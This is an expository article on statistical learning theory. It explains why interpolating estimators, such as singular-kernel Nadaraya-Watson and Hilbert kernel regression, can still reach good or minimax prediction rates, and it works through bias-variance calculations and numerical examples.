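# Exact fit and good prediction: is explicit regularisation needed when an estimator interpolates its data?

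## Why are estimators expected to give up exact fit?

An estimator is a rule that turns a set of observations into predictions for new cases. It interpolates its training data, or fits them exactly, when it reproduces every observed response, including the random error in each. Statisticians have long advised against this, teaching that a good estimator should deliberately miss some training points so that its curve is smoother and steadier. The usual method is explicit regularisation, in which the analyst chooses a penalty, constraint or stopping rule that allows some training error in return for a simpler solution.

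Since 2018 a series of theorems and experiments has put that advice in doubt. Neural networks often fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, 2018) proved that a certain weighted average passes through every noisy point and still learns as fast as any method can. The older advice rests on a short, correct calculation and on a further assumption about how noise at the training points affects predictions between them.

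### The prediction problem

Suppose an analyst has n training pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and each y is a numerical response, such as the length of a hospital stay. The task is to predict the response Y that goes with a new input X from the same population. If the cost of a miss is its square, the best prediction at x is the average response of all cases with that input, f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. This is the regression function. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, point out that one can then always write

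Y = f(X) + ε

simply by defining ε as Y − f(X). The leftover ε, the label noise, has mean zero by construction. Its variance is σ², and the standard calculation takes that variance to be the same at every input and the noise to be independent from case to case.

Even an analyst who knew f would have an average squared error of σ². Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, define excess risk as an estimator's expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any function could achieve. Under squared error, that minimum is σ², and the excess risk is the average of (f̂(X) − f(X))², where f̂ is the estimate.

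### How the error splits

Many standard estimators are weighted sums of the training responses:

f̂(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

The weights depend on the inputs and on the point x, but not on the responses. Averages over neighbours have this form, and so do least squares, ridge regression and smoothing splines. Putting f(xᵢ) + εᵢ in place of each yᵢ gives

f̂(x) − f(x) = [Σ wᵢ(x)f(xᵢ) − f(x)] + Σ wᵢ(x)εᵢ

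Now hold the inputs fixed and imagine drawing the noise afresh many times. The bracket never changes. It is the bias, the gap between the average prediction and the truth. The last sum averages to zero and fluctuates from draw to draw, and its mean square is the variance of the prediction. Since the noise terms are independent, that variance is σ² Σ wᵢ(x)². Squaring the whole line produces a cross term as well, but its average is zero. Adding the noise in the new response gives the bias-variance decomposition:

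expected squared error at x = σ² + bias² + σ² Σ wᵢ(x)²

The variance depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares. For non-negative weights that add up to one, this sum is 1/n when all are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. Spreading the weight averages out noise, but it also includes training points further from x, where f may have a different value, which adds bias.

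*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) gives a more general version that also averages over the training inputs, so the variance includes the effect of where the inputs happen to fall.

### One neighbour or many

The k-nearest-neighbour estimator predicts at x by averaging the responses of the k training points closest to x. Each has weight 1/k, so the sum of squared weights is 1/k. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, state the result:

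expected squared error at x = σ² + [f(x) − average of f over the k nearest inputs]² + σ²/k

With k = 1 the estimator interpolates (as long as no two cases share an input), because the nearest neighbour of a training input is that input itself, and the prediction there is the observed response, including its noise. The variance is σ² at every x, whatever the sample size. More data bring the nearest neighbour closer and so shrink the bias, but the prediction still includes all the noise in that neighbour's response. The total error therefore approaches 2σ², twice the lowest achievable error. Hastie and colleagues compared one nearest neighbour with least squares on 500 training points with noise variance 1, where f was linear in one of up to ten input variables. The error of least squares stayed slightly above 1, and that of one nearest neighbour was always above 2.

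An example shows what happens as k grows. Let f(x) = 10x², with training inputs 0.01 apart between −1 and 1, a noise variance of 1, and a prediction at x = 0.

| k | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.0001 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 33 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 61 | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.112 |
| 101 | 0.723 | 0.010 | 0.732 |

Increasing the number of neighbours, k, from one to 33 cuts the excess error about 26-fold. Beyond 33, the average includes points too far up the sides of the parabola, and the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance. The plot of error against k is therefore U-shaped, with the exact fit (k = 1) at the top of the left arm.

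Hastie and colleagues found the same U shape in a simulation with 80 observations and 20 input variables, where squared error was lowest at about k = 5 neighbours. The responses contained no label noise, so all the variance came from the random placement of the inputs. The U shape also depends on the measure of error. When they scored the same predictions as classifications, error fell or held steady up to 20 neighbours. If the true probability of a class is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.6, the squared bias is considerable but the decision is still correct.

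### The advice to smooth

Dar and colleagues give the general reason for the U-shaped error curve. As a family of functions grows richer, bias usually falls because the family contains better approximations to f, but variance usually rises because the fit depends more on the particular training sample. Error is therefore lowest at an intermediate richness, and a family rich enough to fit the data exactly is normally well past that point.

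In their textbook, Hastie and colleagues warn that a model with zero training error is overfitted and will usually predict new cases badly. James, Witten and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, a less technical companion to that textbook, call the U-shaped test error "a fundamental property of statistical learning" that holds for any data set and any method. Their standard example of low bias with high variance is a curve drawn through every training observation. Gardos (2026), in *Generalization*, still teaches the U shape with polynomials, where training error falls to zero as the degree rises but error on new data is lowest for a cubic. According to Bartlett and colleagues, the rule of thumb is so widespread that many people use "overfitting" to mean both a fit that is too close and the poor predictions that are supposed to follow from it.

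Ridge regression is one common way to follow the advice. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients β that minimise the squared training error. Ridge adds a cost on their size, and minimises

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

A larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero, which adds bias and reduces variance. This is worthwhile when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. With a single coefficient β and an input column of unit length, ridge divides the least-squares estimate by 1 + λ. The squared bias is then λ²β²/(1 + λ)² and the variance is σ²/(1 + λ)². Their sum is smallest at λ = σ²/β², so in this case some penalty always gives a smaller sum than none if there is any noise. The analyst does not know β, and so has to estimate a good λ, usually by cross-validation, which sets aside parts of the data in turn and scores the predictions on them.

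A smoothing spline applies the same idea to curves. It minimises the squared training error plus λ times the integral of the squared second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Hastie and colleagues show that this is a generalised form of ridge regression. The method breaks the responses into component patterns and multiplies each by 1/(1 + λd), where d is zero for straight lines and larger for patterns that wiggle more. The sum of these multipliers, called the effective degrees of freedom, falls towards 2 as λ grows and the curve approaches the least-squares line, and rises towards n as λ goes to zero and the curve comes to pass through every point.

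One demonstration fits a spline to 100 noisy observations of a wavy function. With 5 degrees of freedom, the spline flattens the function's peaks and valleys. With 15, it begins to follow individual points. Prediction error is lowest at 9. This is good evidence for smoothing over this range, but an exact fit would take 100 degrees of freedom, far more than any of the three fits shown uses.

### From the training points to the space between them

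The case against interpolation is that an exact fit copies the noise, which causes high variance, and that a good estimator must therefore give up some fit.

The first two steps are beyond dispute at the training inputs. A weighted sum that fits exactly must give yᵢ a weight of 1 at xᵢ and every other response a weight of 0, so its variance there is σ². The same conclusion follows from a result of Hastie and colleagues, who show that the expected error on fresh responses at the training inputs exceeds the expected training error by (2/n) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the fitted value and the covariance measures how strongly each response affects its own prediction. For an exact fit, ŷᵢ equals yᵢ, so each covariance is σ² and the difference is 2σ². Training error is zero, so the expected error on fresh responses is also 2σ² for every interpolating estimator, however smooth or irregular.

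However, new cases seldom fall exactly on old inputs, and the algebra does not cover the gaps between them. As Dar and colleagues point out, we can infer little about error at new inputs from zero error at the training inputs alone. Extending the conclusion to new inputs requires the further premise that fitting a point exactly forces the prediction to follow that point's noise over a sizeable region around it.

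The premise is true for one nearest neighbour. Each response fixes the prediction at every point closer to its input than to any other, and these regions fill the whole space. James and colleagues assume something similar about flexible curves in general. They explain that such a curve has high variance because changing one data point may change the estimate considerably. An interpolating curve must move at the changed point, but how far the change spreads depends on the method.

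Fitting noise at the training points need not affect predictions elsewhere. The lecture slides of Introduction to Machine Learning describe a procedure that fits any model in the ordinary way, stores the training data as well, and returns the stored response whenever a new input matches an old one. Training error is then zero, but at all other inputs the predictions and their variance are those of the original model. Nobody would recommend this procedure, but it shows that exact fit does not logically imply poor prediction.

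James and colleagues give a less artificial example in a late chapter of the same book. They drew 20 observations from a sine curve with modest noise and fitted splines with a growing number of basis functions, the building blocks of the fitted curve. With 20 functions there is only one exact fit, and it swings wildly between the points. With 42 there are infinitely many, and they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which has lower variance. They conclude that the bias-variance trade-off still holds, but that the number of basis functions is a poor measure of flexibility once a model interpolates. They also note that ridge regression with a well-chosen λ would have predicted better still. The example therefore counts against the premise but doesn't support dropping the penalty.

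### Penalties and tuning parameters

People often confuse whether an estimator needs a penalty that allows training error with whether it needs a tuning parameter, meaning any number the analyst sets to trade bias against variance. In the textbook methods, raising k or λ both lowers the variance and moves the fit off the training points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* defines regularisation methods broadly, as techniques for combating overfitting, so both the penalty and the tuning parameter would count as regularisation.

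An estimator can trade bias against variance without giving up exact fit. The estimator that Belkin and colleagues studied averages the training points within a radius h, called the bandwidth. Changing h shifts the balance between bias and variance, but the training error stays at zero.

Implicit regularisation is a preference for some exact solutions over others that comes from the method, the algorithm or the data rather than from a penalty. The choice of the smallest coefficients in the spline example is implicit regularisation. Bartlett and colleagues use the term only for the effect of the optimisation algorithm, and call the effect of the data self-induced regularisation.

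Consistency and the minimax rate are two standards for judging an estimator. An estimator is consistent if its excess risk tends to zero as the sample size n grows. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any estimator can reduce its worst-case error over a class of functions. For functions of d variables that change by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs, that rate is n^(−2/(2+d)), which is n^(−2/3) with one variable and n^(−1/6) with ten.

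Averaging over the k nearest neighbours can reach the minimax rate. The k nearest inputs lie within a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d), so the squared bias is at most of order (k/n)^(2/d). Balancing this against the variance, σ²/k, gives the minimax rate with k of order n^(2/(2+d)). But k then has to grow with the sample size, so the average no longer interpolates the data. Before 2018 this looked like another reason to think that an estimator could not both fit its data exactly and achieve a good rate.

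The harm from fitting noise exactly can persist to different degrees as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the harm vanishes, as it does when the estimator is consistent. It is tempered if the harm persists but stays in proportion to the noise, and catastrophic if the harm is large even when the noise is slight. One-nearest-neighbour regression is tempered because its excess risk tends to the noise variance, σ². The method behaves similarly in classification. As Belkin and colleagues recount, Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that its error rate tends to a limit no more than twice the lowest achievable.

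## How can a curve pass through every noisy point and still predict as well as possible?

Averaging over many neighbours removes most of the noise that a single nearest neighbour keeps, but it loses the single neighbour's exact fit to the data. An estimator can do both if it averages many responses almost everywhere and moves all the weight to one response only very close to that response's input. The weighted average that Belkin and colleagues studied does this with a short formula.

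### Weights that grow without limit

The formula is a version of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a smoothing method from 1964, which predicts with a weighted average of the training responses:

f̂(x) = Σ yᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The kernel K converts distance into weight, and the bandwidth h sets the scale of distance. The simplest kernel equals 1 for training points within h of x and 0 for all others, so the estimate at x is the plain average of the responses in that window. With this kernel or the bell-shaped one, a training point has only a modest weight at its own input, so the curve generally misses that point.

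Belkin and colleagues used a singular kernel, meaning one that grows without limit as the distance goes to zero:

K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) if ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and K(u) = 0 otherwise

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and a is a positive number that the analyst chooses. With a = 0.4, the kernel value is 1 for a training point at the edge of the window, 6.3 at a distance of a hundredth of the bandwidth, and about 250 at a millionth.

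As x approaches the training input x₁, the kernel value of that point goes to infinity, while the values of all the others stay finite because they lie at a positive distance from x₁. The share of the weight on y₁ therefore tends to 1, and the prediction tends to y₁. At x₁ itself the formula gives infinity over infinity, so Belkin and colleagues define the prediction there as y₁. They stress that this only completes the curve by continuity. The procedure that returns stored responses instead leaves isolated points off the curve.

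The argument works for every bandwidth h. Inside the window, K((x − xᵢ)/h) equals h^a ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a), and the common factor h^a cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The bandwidth therefore only determines which training points enter the average, and the window around a training input always contains that training point.

Donald Shepard proposed this kind of weighting in 1968 to draw a surface through irregularly spaced measurements. As Barnhill, Dube and Little (1983) write it, Shepard's surface is Σ Fᵢdᵢ^(−p) / Σ dᵢ^(−p), where Fᵢ is the measurement at point i, dᵢ is the distance to that point and p is positive. Work on such surfaces studied their geometry and did not consider noise. According to Belkin and colleagues, Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak gave the first statistical guarantee in 1998, when they proved consistency for the kernel with a = d and no cut-off, which has no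 bandwidth to tune. Their proof gave no rate. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra found the first rates for interpolating methods in 2018, but these were slower than the best possible.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the variance of the label noise is at most σ² at every input. It also assumes that the probability density of the inputs stays between two positive constants wherever inputs occur. The lower constant rules out regions where the analyst has to predict but has almost no data.

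The remaining assumption concerns the smoothness of the regression function f, which a number β measures. For β up to 1, there must be a constant L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β

for every pair of inputs. With β = 1 the function changes by no more than L times the distance, and a smaller β allows more jagged functions. For β between 1 and 2, f must have a gradient, and the straight-line approximation to f from any point x′ may be wrong by at most L‖x − x′‖^β. Functions with bounded curvature satisfy this with β = 2. Statisticians call these sets of functions Hölder classes.

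Suppose that a is less than d/2, where d is the number of input variables, and that h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). Belkin and colleagues then show that, at a fixed input x,

E(f̂(x) − f(x))² ≤ C n^(−2β/(2β+d))

where C does not depend on the sample size n. This is the minimax rate, the limit even for estimators that are free to miss the training points. With one input variable, raising β from 1 to 2 improves it from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5).

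The bound applies at each input separately. A bound on the average error would be less surprising, since a large error in a small region can have little effect on the average. For β up to 1, the bound on average error follows directly.

For β above 1, the theorem also requires that the density of the inputs vary smoothly and that the whole window around x lie inside the region where inputs occur. Near the edge of that region, most neighbours lie on one side of x, so the slope of f causes a bias that would largely cancel in a complete window. The published version adds the window condition, which was missing from the 2018 preprint by Belkin and colleagues.

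### Why the noise still averages out

The proof is mostly the standard one for ordinary kernels. For a fixed input x, the weights are wᵢ = Kᵢ/ΣKⱼ, where Kᵢ = K((x − xᵢ)/h). They are never negative and add up to one.

The bias is Σ wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f(x)). Every training point with a positive weight lies within h of x, so for β up to 1 each difference is at most Lh^β in size. A weighted average of these differences cannot be larger than the largest of them, so

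squared bias ≤ L²h^(2β)

The singularity makes no difference here. Any non-negative kernel with the same cut-off has the same bound.

For β between 1 and 2 this bound is too loose, because a function with a slope can change by order h across the window. But the slope raises f on one side of x and lowers it on the other, and these contributions cancel on average when the density is nearly equal on the two sides. This leaves a squared bias of order h^(2β), plus a term of no larger order than the variance, which arises because a finite number of random inputs never balance perfectly.

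The variance is where a singular kernel might be expected to fail, since a very large weight on one response brings in that response's noise. The variance is at most

σ² ΣKᵢ² / (ΣKᵢ)²

The denominator, ΣKᵢ, is at least the number of training points in the window, because the kernel is at least 1 throughout it. On average that number is at least a constant times nh^d, since the window's volume is proportional to h^d. Belkin and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its mean, to show that the probability of the number being less than half its average shrinks exponentially as nh^d grows. So does the probability that the window is empty, in which case the estimator predicts zero.

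In the numerator, the expected value of ΣKᵢ² is at most a constant times nh^d ∫K(u)²du. If the integral is finite, dividing by the square of nh^d gives

variance ≤ Cσ²/(nh^d)

which is the same order as the variance of a plain average over the window.

The condition a < d/2 comes from this integral. At distance r from the centre, the squared kernel is r^(−2a), and the amount of volume at that distance is proportional to r^(d−1). The integral is therefore a multiple of

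∫₀¹ r^(−2a) r^(d−1) dr

which equals 1/(d − 2a) when a is less than d/2 and is infinite otherwise. A kernel can thus grow without limit and still be square-integrable, as long as it grows slowly enough. With more input variables it may grow faster, because less of the window's volume lies near the centre. As Belkin and colleagues note, the analysis also covers non-singular kernels that are square-integrable.

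Finally, the analyst chooses the bandwidth h. Increasing h reduces the variance bound, 1/(nh^d), but raises the bias bound, h^(2β). Their sum has the smallest order when the two are equal, which happens when h^(2β+d) = 1/n. Substituting this h into either bound gives n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

At this bandwidth, the window narrows as the sample grows but holds more points. With β = 1 and a single input spread evenly between 0 and 1, it holds about 200 of 1,000 training points and about 20,000 of 1,000,000.

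### A worked example

For example, suppose one input variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with n = 1,000 training points and a = 0.4. For β = 1, the theorem's bandwidth is 1,000^(−1/3), or 0.1, so the window at x = 0.5 runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and holds about 200 points.

The average kernel value in the window is ∫₀¹ u^(−0.4) du = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the 200 values add up to about 333. The average squared value is ∫₀¹ u^(−0.8) du = 1/0.2 = 5, so the squares add up to about 1,000. The variance of the prediction is then about σ² × 1,000/333², or 0.009σ². This is a large-sample approximation, and a finer calculation for 1,000 points gives about 0.008σ². A plain average of the same 200 responses has a variance of σ²/200, or 0.005σ².

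Exact fit therefore increases the variance here, even though the rate is unchanged. With one input variable, the ratio of the two variances tends to (1 − a)²/(1 − 2a) as the number of points in the window grows. This limit is 1.8 for a = 0.4 and 13 for a = 0.49, the value that Belkin and colleagues used in their plots. For a = 0.49, however, convergence is so slow that the ratio is still only between two and three with 200 points in the window. The constant C in the theorem absorbs such factors.

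In return, the singular kernel has less bias, because it puts more weight on nearby points. If f has constant curvature, its squared bias is about half that of the plain average at the same bandwidth. *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2018) describes the same trade-off for nearest-neighbour methods, where interpolating weights reduce bias but give higher variance than equal weights.

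The bandwidth still has to be right. Let f(x) = 10(x − ½)², a parabola like the one in the nearest-neighbour example, and let σ² = 1. With 1,000 training points and a = 0.4 again, the approximate errors at x = 0.5 are as follows.

| Bandwidth h | Points in window | Variance | Squared bias | Excess error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | 0.037 | under 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.016 | under 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0 |
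| 0.1 | 200 | 0.0081 | 0.0005 | 0.0086 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 0.0042 | 0.0085 | 0.0127 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 800 | 0.0021 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0 |

The excess error follows the usual U shape as the bandwidth increases, with a minimum of roughly 0.0078 at a bandwidth of about 0.13. A plain average at its own best bandwidth reaches about 0.0061. The training error is zero in every row. According to the survey by Bartlett and colleagues, the bandwidth alone determines the bias-variance trade-off, and the training error cannot be used to tell whether the estimator smooths too much or too little.

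### A smooth curve with very narrow spikes

The variance is low because the curve departs from a smooth average only in tiny regions. In the example, the training point nearest to a new input is on average 0.0005 away. At that distance its kernel value is about 8.3, which gives it about 2.5% of the total weight, five times its share in a plain average. The other 199 or so points still determine nearly all of the prediction.

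A training point has half the weight only when its kernel value equals the sum of all the others, about 333. This happens only within about 5 × 10^(−8) of its input, a ten-thousandth of the average distance to the nearest training point. All 1,000 of these regions together cover about 0.01% of the interval. If an analyst plotted the curve at 1,000 random values of x, there would be roughly a 90% chance that none fell inside one of these regions, and the plot would then show a slightly uneven curve that appeared to miss its data.

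A single response also has a noticeable but minor influence in a wider region around its spike. A training point has at least a tenth of the weight within about 1.2 × 10^(−5) of its input, and these regions together cover about 2.4% of the interval.

The same reasoning explains the condition a < d/2 more intuitively. Let N be the number of training points in the window. A point has half the weight when its kernel value is of order N, which happens at a distance of order N^(−1/a) bandwidths. The region within that distance occupies a fraction of order N^(−d/a) of the window's volume, so all N such regions occupy a fraction of order N^(1−d/a). Inside them, the prediction contains noise with a variance of order σ². The spikes therefore add about σ²N^(1−d/a) to the average error, which is of smaller order than the ordinary variance of σ²/N exactly when a < d/2.

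The spikes' effect on prediction error also shrinks quickly as the training set grows. In the one-variable example, with a million training points and a bandwidth of 0.01, the variance is about 0.00009σ², and the regions where one point has half the weight cover about 0.00001% of the interval.

With many input variables, the spikes need not be especially sharp. Suppose there are ten inputs, a = 4, and the window again holds 200 evenly spread points. A training point then has at least half the weight within about 23% of the bandwidth. Each of these regions fills less than a millionth of the window's volume, so all 200 together cover only about 0.01% of it. Bartlett and colleagues make the related point that the part of the curve responsible for exact fit need not be very irregular in high dimensions, because the training points are far apart.

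The estimator can be written as a sum, f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ. The smooth part, f̂₀, is what an ordinary local average would predict, and it accounts for the good predictions. The spiky part, Δ, equals the observed response minus f̂₀ at each training input, and its average squared size tends to zero as the sample grows. Adding such spikes by hand would make any good estimator interpolate, so one could object that this kind of exact fit is trivial. The singular kernel at least produces both parts from a single formula.

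Belkin and colleagues also mention capping the kernel at some value κ, so that it no longer goes to infinity. The cap then controls the training error, while h controls most of the trade-off between bias and variance. In the worked example, a cap of about 333 gives each training point half the weight at its own input, which raises the mean squared training error from zero to about 0.25σ². Yet the capped and uncapped curves differ on only 0.01% of the interval, and the average variance changes by less than 0.0001σ². Lowering the cap to 1 turns the kernel into a plain average, with a training error close to σ².

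All of this assumes that new inputs arrive at random, so that they seldom fall on a spike. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider an adversary who can shift each new input by up to a distance r before the estimator predicts. If a training point is within reach, the adversary can move the input onto it, and any interpolating estimator reproduces that point's noise. Peng and Yang prove a lower bound that applies to every interpolating estimator and contains an extra term, the average over inputs of the largest squared noise within reach.

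With 1,000 evenly spread training points and r = 0.001, about 86% of new inputs have a training point within distance r. The average squared error under attack is therefore at least about 0.86σ², roughly a hundred times the variance without an attack. More data makes this worse at a fixed r, since the adversary has more noisy points to choose from. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. An estimator that smooths over the noise avoids the extra term, so giving up exact fit improves the achievable rate under this measure of error.

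### Smoother functions and unknown smoothness

A local average with non-negative weights cannot benefit from smoothness beyond β = 2. At the bottom of a parabola, for instance, f is higher at every neighbouring input than at x, so any such average is too high by an amount of order h², even though a parabola is infinitely differentiable.

Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022), in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, removed this limit by combining singular kernels with local polynomials. To predict at x, a local polynomial estimator fits a polynomial to the responses in the window by kernel-weighted least squares and returns the polynomial's value at x. The degree is usually the largest whole number below β. With degree zero, the polynomial is a constant and the method reduces to the Nadaraya-Watson estimator.

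The prediction is still a weighted sum of the responses, but some weights may now be negative. This lets the estimator reproduce any polynomial of the chosen degree exactly when there is no noise. Within the window, a function of smoothness β differs from such a polynomial by at most a multiple of h^β, and only this difference causes bias. As long as the total size of the weights stays bounded, the squared bias is of order h^(2β) and the variance remains of order σ²/(nh^d). Balancing the two in the same way gives the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for every positive β. The gain can be large with many inputs. With ten, the error falls as n^(−1/6) for β = 1 and as n^(−2/3) for β = 10.

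The estimator also still fits the data exactly after this change. As x approaches a training input, that point's weight in the least-squares problem grows without limit, which forces the fitted polynomial through that point. The result holds only with high probability, because a local polynomial needs enough well-spread points in each window to determine its coefficients, and random inputs occasionally leave a window without them. Belkin and colleagues had already announced the result for functions of one variable, but without giving the proof.

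Chhor and colleagues also made the estimator continuous. The kernel with a sharp cut-off drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the window, so the curve jumps slightly whenever a training point enters or leaves. A kernel such as ‖u‖^(−a)(1 − ‖u‖)², cut off at the same place, has the same kind of singularity at the centre but fades to zero at the edge. In Belkin and colleagues' plots for one input variable, the curves from this kernel look less irregular.

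The best bandwidth depends on β, the smoothness of the regression function, which an analyst rarely knows. Training error cannot be used to choose the bandwidth, because it is zero for every candidate. Chhor and colleagues solved this with sample splitting and aggregation. They use one part of the data to build interpolating estimators, each suited to a different β, and the other part to measure how well each one predicts. They then combine the estimators, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. If the weights add up to one, the combination still passes through every point that all the candidates pass through.

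The combined curve may not fit the responses that the analyst set aside for the comparison. To fix this, the analyst can swap the two parts of the data to get a second curve that fits the remaining points, then blend the two curves so that each has full weight at its own training inputs. At any x, the squared error of the blend is no larger than that of the worse curve, so blending does not worsen the rate.

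The adaptive estimator of Chhor and colleagues is continuous, interpolates the data and reaches the minimax rate for squared error averaged over the inputs, without knowing β. In the 2024 journal version, they conclude that interpolation can be "fundamentally decoupled" from the bias-variance trade-off in this setting. The analyst still has to manage that trade-off, using held-out data and a choice of bandwidth, but without accepting any training error.

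## What happens if such an estimator is too local, too global or not tuned at all?

A singular kernel guarantees an exact fit but not good predictions. Some interpolating local averages stay inaccurate however much data the analyst collects. Whether this happens depends on how the estimator divides weight between near and distant training points, and on whether the analyst can adjust that division.

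### One neighbour or a few

The one-nearest-neighbour rule is as local as an average can be. In classification with two possible labels, let r be the probability of the less likely label at an input x. The best possible classifier predicts the more likely label and is wrong with probability r. As the sample grows, the nearest neighbour gets so close to x that its label is in effect a second, independent draw from the same distribution. The rule is wrong when the two draws differ, so its probability of error at x approaches 2r(1 − r).

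Averaging this over all inputs gives the bound that Cover and Hart published in 1967. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) states that the rule's limiting error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest achievable error rate. The limit is therefore at most 18% if R is 10%, and at most 1.98% if R is 1%. The rule has no tuning parameter that could lower this limit.

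Belkin, Hsu and Mitra also studied simplicial interpolation, which averages the responses of a few neighbours instead of using just one. The method joins the training inputs into simplices, which are triangles for two input variables and tetrahedra for three. With d input variables, each simplex has d + 1 corners, and the prediction inside it is the linear function that matches the responses at those corners. With one variable, the method joins adjacent points with straight lines.

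Each prediction is a weighted average of d + 1 responses, so some of the noise cancels. At a random position in a simplex, the sum of squared weights averages 2/(d + 2). For evenly spread inputs, the excess risk therefore tends to at most 2/(d + 2) times the noise variance. This bound is two thirds of the noise variance with one variable, a sixth with ten and about 2% with a hundred.

The gain over one nearest neighbour is even larger in classification. Suppose the correct label is the same throughout a simplex, but one corner has the wrong label. With d variables, the nearest-neighbour rule then predicts wrongly on about 1/d of the simplex. Simplicial interpolation predicts wrongly only where that corner has more than half the weight, which is a half-size copy of the simplex with 1/2^d of its volume. With ten variables, this is less than a thousandth of the simplex, compared with roughly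 a tenth for the nearest-neighbour rule.

These limits assume that the simplices are small, and the number of training points needed for this grows exponentially with d. The method is less local than one nearest neighbour, but for any fixed d it still averages a fixed number of responses, so some of the noise remains however large the training set is.

### A kernel with no bandwidth

At the other extreme, an estimator can average all n responses for every prediction. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*, used the weights

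wᵢ(x) = ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−d) / Σ ‖x − xⱼ‖^(−d)

The untuned estimators come from the singular kernel ‖u‖^(−d). Without a cut-off, there is no window for a bandwidth to set, so the bandwidth drops out of the formula. As Chhor and colleagues point out in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, the analyst therefore cannot control the bias.

The exponent d nevertheless produces a workable balance. The number of training points between distances r and 2r from x is roughly proportional to r^d, and each has a weight proportional to r^(−d), so every such shell has about the same total weight. As the sample grows, the nearest points move closer to x and the number of shells increases, so each shell has a smaller share of the weight. The combined influence of the distant shells therefore shrinks, as does that of the few nearest points.

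Devroye and colleagues proved that the estimate converges in probability whenever the responses are bounded and the inputs have a density, so the chance of an error above any given size tends to zero as observations accumulate. They also proved that the estimate need not converge almost surely, so the error at a fixed input may keep rising above some given size however many observations are added. According to Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, almost sure convergence fails even when the regression function is constant.

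The speed of convergence remained unknown for more than twenty years. Mitra and Sire, in *Parameter-free Statistically Consistent Interpolation* (2021), proved that wherever the density of the inputs is positive, and under mild conditions on f and the noise,

E(f̂(x) − f(x))² ≈ σ²(x)/ln n

for large n, where σ²(x) is the noise variance at x. Nearly all of this is variance, because the squared bias is at most of order 1/(ln n)². In a later version, Mitra and Sire (2021), in *AI without networks*, interpret ln n as the effective number of points in the average. With a million training points, that is only about 14.

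This is extremely slow. At a million points the formula gives an error of about 0.07σ², roughly 800 times the variance of the tuned one-variable estimator with a = 0.4 and a bandwidth of 0.01. Reaching 0.01σ² would take about 10^43 observations. The formula does not depend on the number of input variables, d, but the tuned rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is still faster for every d once n is large enough, because any fixed positive power of n eventually outgrows a logarithm.

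The spikes in the curve are the main reason for the slow rate. Mitra and Sire show that the expected weight of a training point near x tends to 1/(1 + pn ln n), where p is the probability that a random input falls closer to x than that point does. The point therefore has about half the weight when p is 1/(n ln n). The n regions where one point has at least half the weight together cover about 1/ln n of the input distribution. With a million points that is around 7%, compared with 0.00001% for the tuned estimator.

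The same calculation explains why almost-sure convergence fails. The probability that the newest of n points has more than half the weight at x is about 1/(n ln n). The sum of these probabilities over n grows without limit, though only as fast as ln ln n. Mitra and Sire therefore argue, heuristically, that such points keep arriving forever, and each one moves the prediction at x a long way towards its noisy response. But they are very rare, with an expected number of about 0.7 between the millionth and the trillionth observation.

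Without a bandwidth, the estimator is also biased where data are scarce. If the density falls smoothly to zero at x, the bias there generally tends to a non-zero constant, because distant responses never lose their influence.

A method with nothing to tune has some practical appeal. Mitra and Sire extended the estimate to predict the movements of small groups of fish, and it outperformed both the best mathematical models of that species and neural networks. Since the error is proportional to σ², the slow rate matters least when the noise is small.

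### Other exponents

With no cut-off, the exponent is the only number left to adjust. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, worked out what happens when it differs from d. They considered classification with labels +1 and −1. Every input has a correct label, and each training label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, where p is less than one half. At a new input, the classifier predicts the sign of

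Σ yᵢ / ‖x − xᵢ‖^a

and at a training input it returns the training label. Barzilai and colleagues measured the clean error, which is the probability that the prediction at a new input differs from the correct label, in the limit of a large sample. For one nearest neighbour, the clean error is p.

If a is greater than d, overfitting is tempered. The clean error then satisfies

C₁ p^c ≤ clean error ≤ C₂ p (ln(1/p))^(1/(1 − d/a))

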